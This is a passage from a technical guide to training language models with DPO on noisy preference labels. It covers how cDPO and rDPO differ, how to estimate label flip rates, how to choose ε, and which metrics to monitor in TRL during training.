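This is cDPO, because the rDPO formula has a minus sign in the middle and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The plus sign is unlikely to be a misprint, since Sun and colleagues repeat it in a second formula and describe the loss as label smoothing. They use the second formula to argue that their method, which sets a separate target margin for each pair, amounts to label smoothing with a different ε per pair. Their argument therefore relates the method to cDPO rather than rDPO.

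The mix-up also affects how to read their results. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the baseline they call rDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 46.8% for DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 23.7% and 22.5%. If the program matched the printed formula, these are small gains for smoothing. If the team ran TRL's "robust" option, they are small gains for the unbiased correction. Without the code or the settings, the results should not count as evidence for either. (The same table has a baseline called R-DPO, with a hyphen, which is a separate method that penalises length.)

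The manuals' wording adds to the confusion. The 0.7.10 manual calls label_smoothing the "robust DPO" parameter from the cDPO report, and a later manual, from before version 0.29, calls rDPO "this conservative loss".

Looking for a plus or minus sign in the code can also mislead, because programs often work with log σ, which is negative, instead of the loss, −log σ. The reversed term therefore follows a minus sign in PyTorch's cDPO code and a plus sign in Zare Chavoshi's rDPO code, the opposite of the written formulas.

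A numerical test avoids the problem. Give the loss function log probabilities that produce a margin of 8, with ε = 0.1, and compare the result with these values:

| Loss | Value at m = 8 |
|---|---|
| DPO, or a setting that has no effect | 0.00 |
| cDPO | 0.80 |
| rDPO | −1.00 |
| cDPO with ε and 1 − ε swapped | 7.20 |

To check that the library applies ε, a user who cannot call the loss function directly can evaluate a partly trained model twice on the same pairs, once with ε = 0 and once with ε = 0.1. If the average margin is 2, the loss should rise by 0.20 under cDPO and fall by 0.25 under rDPO. If the loss does not change, the library is not using the setting. The test does not work at the start of training, when the margin is zero, because DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have a loss of 0.69 there.

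### Estimating η with people

The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is to have experts relabel a random sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. They should be able to declare ties, and these should be left out of the calculation because a label on a tied pair cannot be wrong. In the first relabelled sample of Anthropic-HH described earlier, 13 of 100 labels were wrong and 18 pairs were ties, so the flip rate among the remaining pairs was 13 out of 82, or 16%.

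A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 untied pairs and 4 points with 400.

Experts make mistakes too. If they err on a share e of pairs, independently of the original annotators, they will contradict a share d = η + e − 2ηe of the labels, which gives

η = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 5% and d = 23%, η is 20%.

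A developer can use the same sample to test whether flips are uniform, by comparing the flip rate on pairs where the better response is longer with the rate on pairs where it is shorter. The same test works for other features, such as topic or annotator. In the earlier example of annotators who favour length, the two rates would be 0% and 80%. With a gap like that, no single ε will correct for the flips, and the budget is better spent correcting the labels or collecting new ones under better instructions.

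Repeated labels can replace experts when most pairs have a clear right answer. If two annotators err independently at the same rate, they disagree on d = 2η(1 − η) of pairs. Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

so a disagreement rate of 32% implies a flip rate of 20%.

Three annotators are enough to estimate three different error rates. For each two of them, let c be twice their agreement rate minus 1. If their errors are independent, c₁₂ = (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂), and the other two combinations work the same way. Multiplying two of these values and dividing by the third leaves one annotator:

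(1 − 2η₁)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (1 − 2η₁)² = 0.64 and annotator 1 has an error rate of 10%. Annotators 2 and 3 have error rates of 20% and 30%.

As with raw disagreement rates, differences in taste raise both estimates and shared habits lower them. Experts who check facts and follow written criteria are less affected by either.

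### Validation on noisy labels

Developers usually compare models by how often they rank held-out pairs in the same order as the labels. Those labels contain flips too. Let A be the model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it agrees with the clean label. If flips are uniform, the model matches the noisy label in two ways:

1. It is right and the label is intact, with probability (1 − η)A.
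2. It is wrong and the label is flipped, with probability η(1 − A).

The sum is

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)A

At η = 0.2, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%, one with 75% scores 65%, and a perfect model scores 80%. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink to 1 − 2η = 0.6 times their true size. When two models are evaluated on the same pairs, detecting a given difference in true accuracy therefore takes about 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean labels.

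The formula also gives an estimate of η through cross-validation. A developer splits the data into, say, five parts, trains a ranking model on four of them, tests it on the fifth and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Because no model can match more than 1 − η of the labels on average, a measured accuracy of 74% means that η is at most about 26%. A small set of clean labels turns this limit into an estimate. If the model is right on 90% of the clean set, then

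η = (A − measured accuracy) / (2A − 1) = (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.80 = 0.20

Testing each pair with a model that never trained on it matters because a model that had memorised a flipped label would treat it as correct. Hölder-DPO's estimate uses the training pairs themselves, so it lacks this protection.

This scheme fails when flips are systematic. In the earlier example, the longer response is worse in a quarter of pairs, and annotators wrongly choose it in 80% of those. A perfect model matches 80% of the labels. A model that always prefers the longer response matches 95%, although it is right on only 75% of pairs. Validation on these labels would therefore favour the worse model, and a larger validation set would make that error more certain.

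Flips concentrated on close pairs cause a milder failure. If the labels on those pairs are nearly random, a model that has become better at judging the pairs will score almost no higher against them.

### Choosing ε

Ranking accuracy is a poor guide for choosing ε even when flips are uniform, because ε mainly changes the size of the margins, not their order. The ordinary DPO loss on noisy validation labels is worse because it favours the wrong choice. The table shows the average loss on pairs with P = 0.9 and η = 0.2, using the probabilities each method learns with unlimited data and ε = 0.2.

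| Method | Learned probability | DPO loss, noisy labels | DPO loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

On noisy labels rDPO looks worst, although it has recovered the clean preference exactly. A developer with a clean subset should compute the DPO loss on it. A developer without one can use the rDPO loss on held-out pairs, with ε set to the measured flip rate. If flips are uniform, this loss has the same average as the last column. Scoring with rDPO is safer than training with it because the model has not been trained on the held-out labels and so cannot have memorised them. The scores are comparable only if ε is the same for every candidate.

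Judging the responses that each model writes comes closer to measuring what the developer wants, and it is the only one of these tests that would detect if training had made both responses in every pair less likely. The judge should not share the annotators' biases.

The TRL manual gives 0.1 as a typical value for rDPO and attributes it to the original paper. The evidence for this recommendation is weak, because 0.1 was the lowest value that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried on Anthropic-HH, and a smaller one might have done as well or better.

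An ε of 0.1 is lower than reported disagreement rates, but the gap narrows when those rates are converted to flip rates. People disagreed on 19% to 37% of MT-Bench comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent errors at equal rates, the flip rate would be 11% to 25%. Setting ε to a raw disagreement rate such as 0.3 would therefore overcorrect, which for rDPO can leave pairs without a finite best margin.

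For rDPO, it makes sense to start below the estimated flip rate. If the measured rate is 20%, give or take 4 points, a short search over 0, 0.1 and 0.16 covers the useful range. Every such search should include 0, which is ordinary DPO, so that the correction is selected only if it performs better.

Developers have less reason to match ε to η in cDPO, because smoothing does not undo the flips. They can instead choose ε by the target margin it sets, which is 2.94 at ε = 0.05 and 2.20 at ε = 0.1.

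### What to watch during training

TRL's defaults, three passes over the dataset with no evaluation during training, suit clean data better than noisy data. In the ROPO experiment with 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B performed worse after three passes than after one. Someone training on noisy labels should turn on evaluation, save checkpoints often and expect to use one saved before the end of training.

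TRL logs the share of pairs that the model ranks as labelled (rewards/accuracies) and the average margin (rewards/margins). Memorising flipped labels also raises the margin, so when some labels are flipped, a rising margin does not reliably show that the model is improving, contrary to the older manual.

Training accuracy gives an earlier warning when η is known. At η = 0.2, a model that ranked every pair correctly would match 80% of the training labels. If it matches 95%, it has learned at least three quarters of the flipped ones. For cDPO, the average margin can also reveal memorisation. Suppose everyone prefers the better response, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A model that has learned only the general pattern favours the better response by a margin of 1.05 on every pair, so the logged average is 0.8 × 1.05 − 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.63. A model that has memorised every label has an average margin of 2.20.

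The best single check is accuracy on a few hundred clean pairs, plotted next to training accuracy. Training can stop when training accuracy keeps rising but clean accuracy flattens or falls. With 300 pairs, clean accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a dip between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline unless later checkpoints continue it. Developers who use these pairs to pick the checkpoint and ε need a separate clean set for the final test.

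Two other quantities help to explain a bad result:

- The implicit reward of the preferred response (rewards/chosen). Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely. If this reward also falls steeply, probability is moving to text that nobody has labelled.
- The distance from the reference model. The metrics listed in TRL's manual do not include the KL divergence, but a developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log ratio of their probabilities under the two models. The log ratios on the dataset's own responses are no substitute, because the trained model did not write them.

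The training loss itself is of little use for comparing settings, because a different ε changes its scale.

β, ε and the stopping point partly do the same job, so tuning one changes the best value of the others. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, the model can change the log odds between two responses by up to 22 at β = 0.1 and by up to 44 at β = 0.05. A developer who halves β after tuning ε has therefore doubled the room for memorised errors. Under rDPO there is no such limit, so the number of steps and the learning rate decide how far the model moves, and each value of ε needs its own stopping point.

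The simplest approach is to tune β and the stopping point with ordinary DPO first, then add ε and retune the stopping point each time. This also provides a fair baseline for the robust losses. If rDPO does no better on clean pairs than a DPO run stopped at the right point, the flips are probably too few or too systematic for the correction to help.
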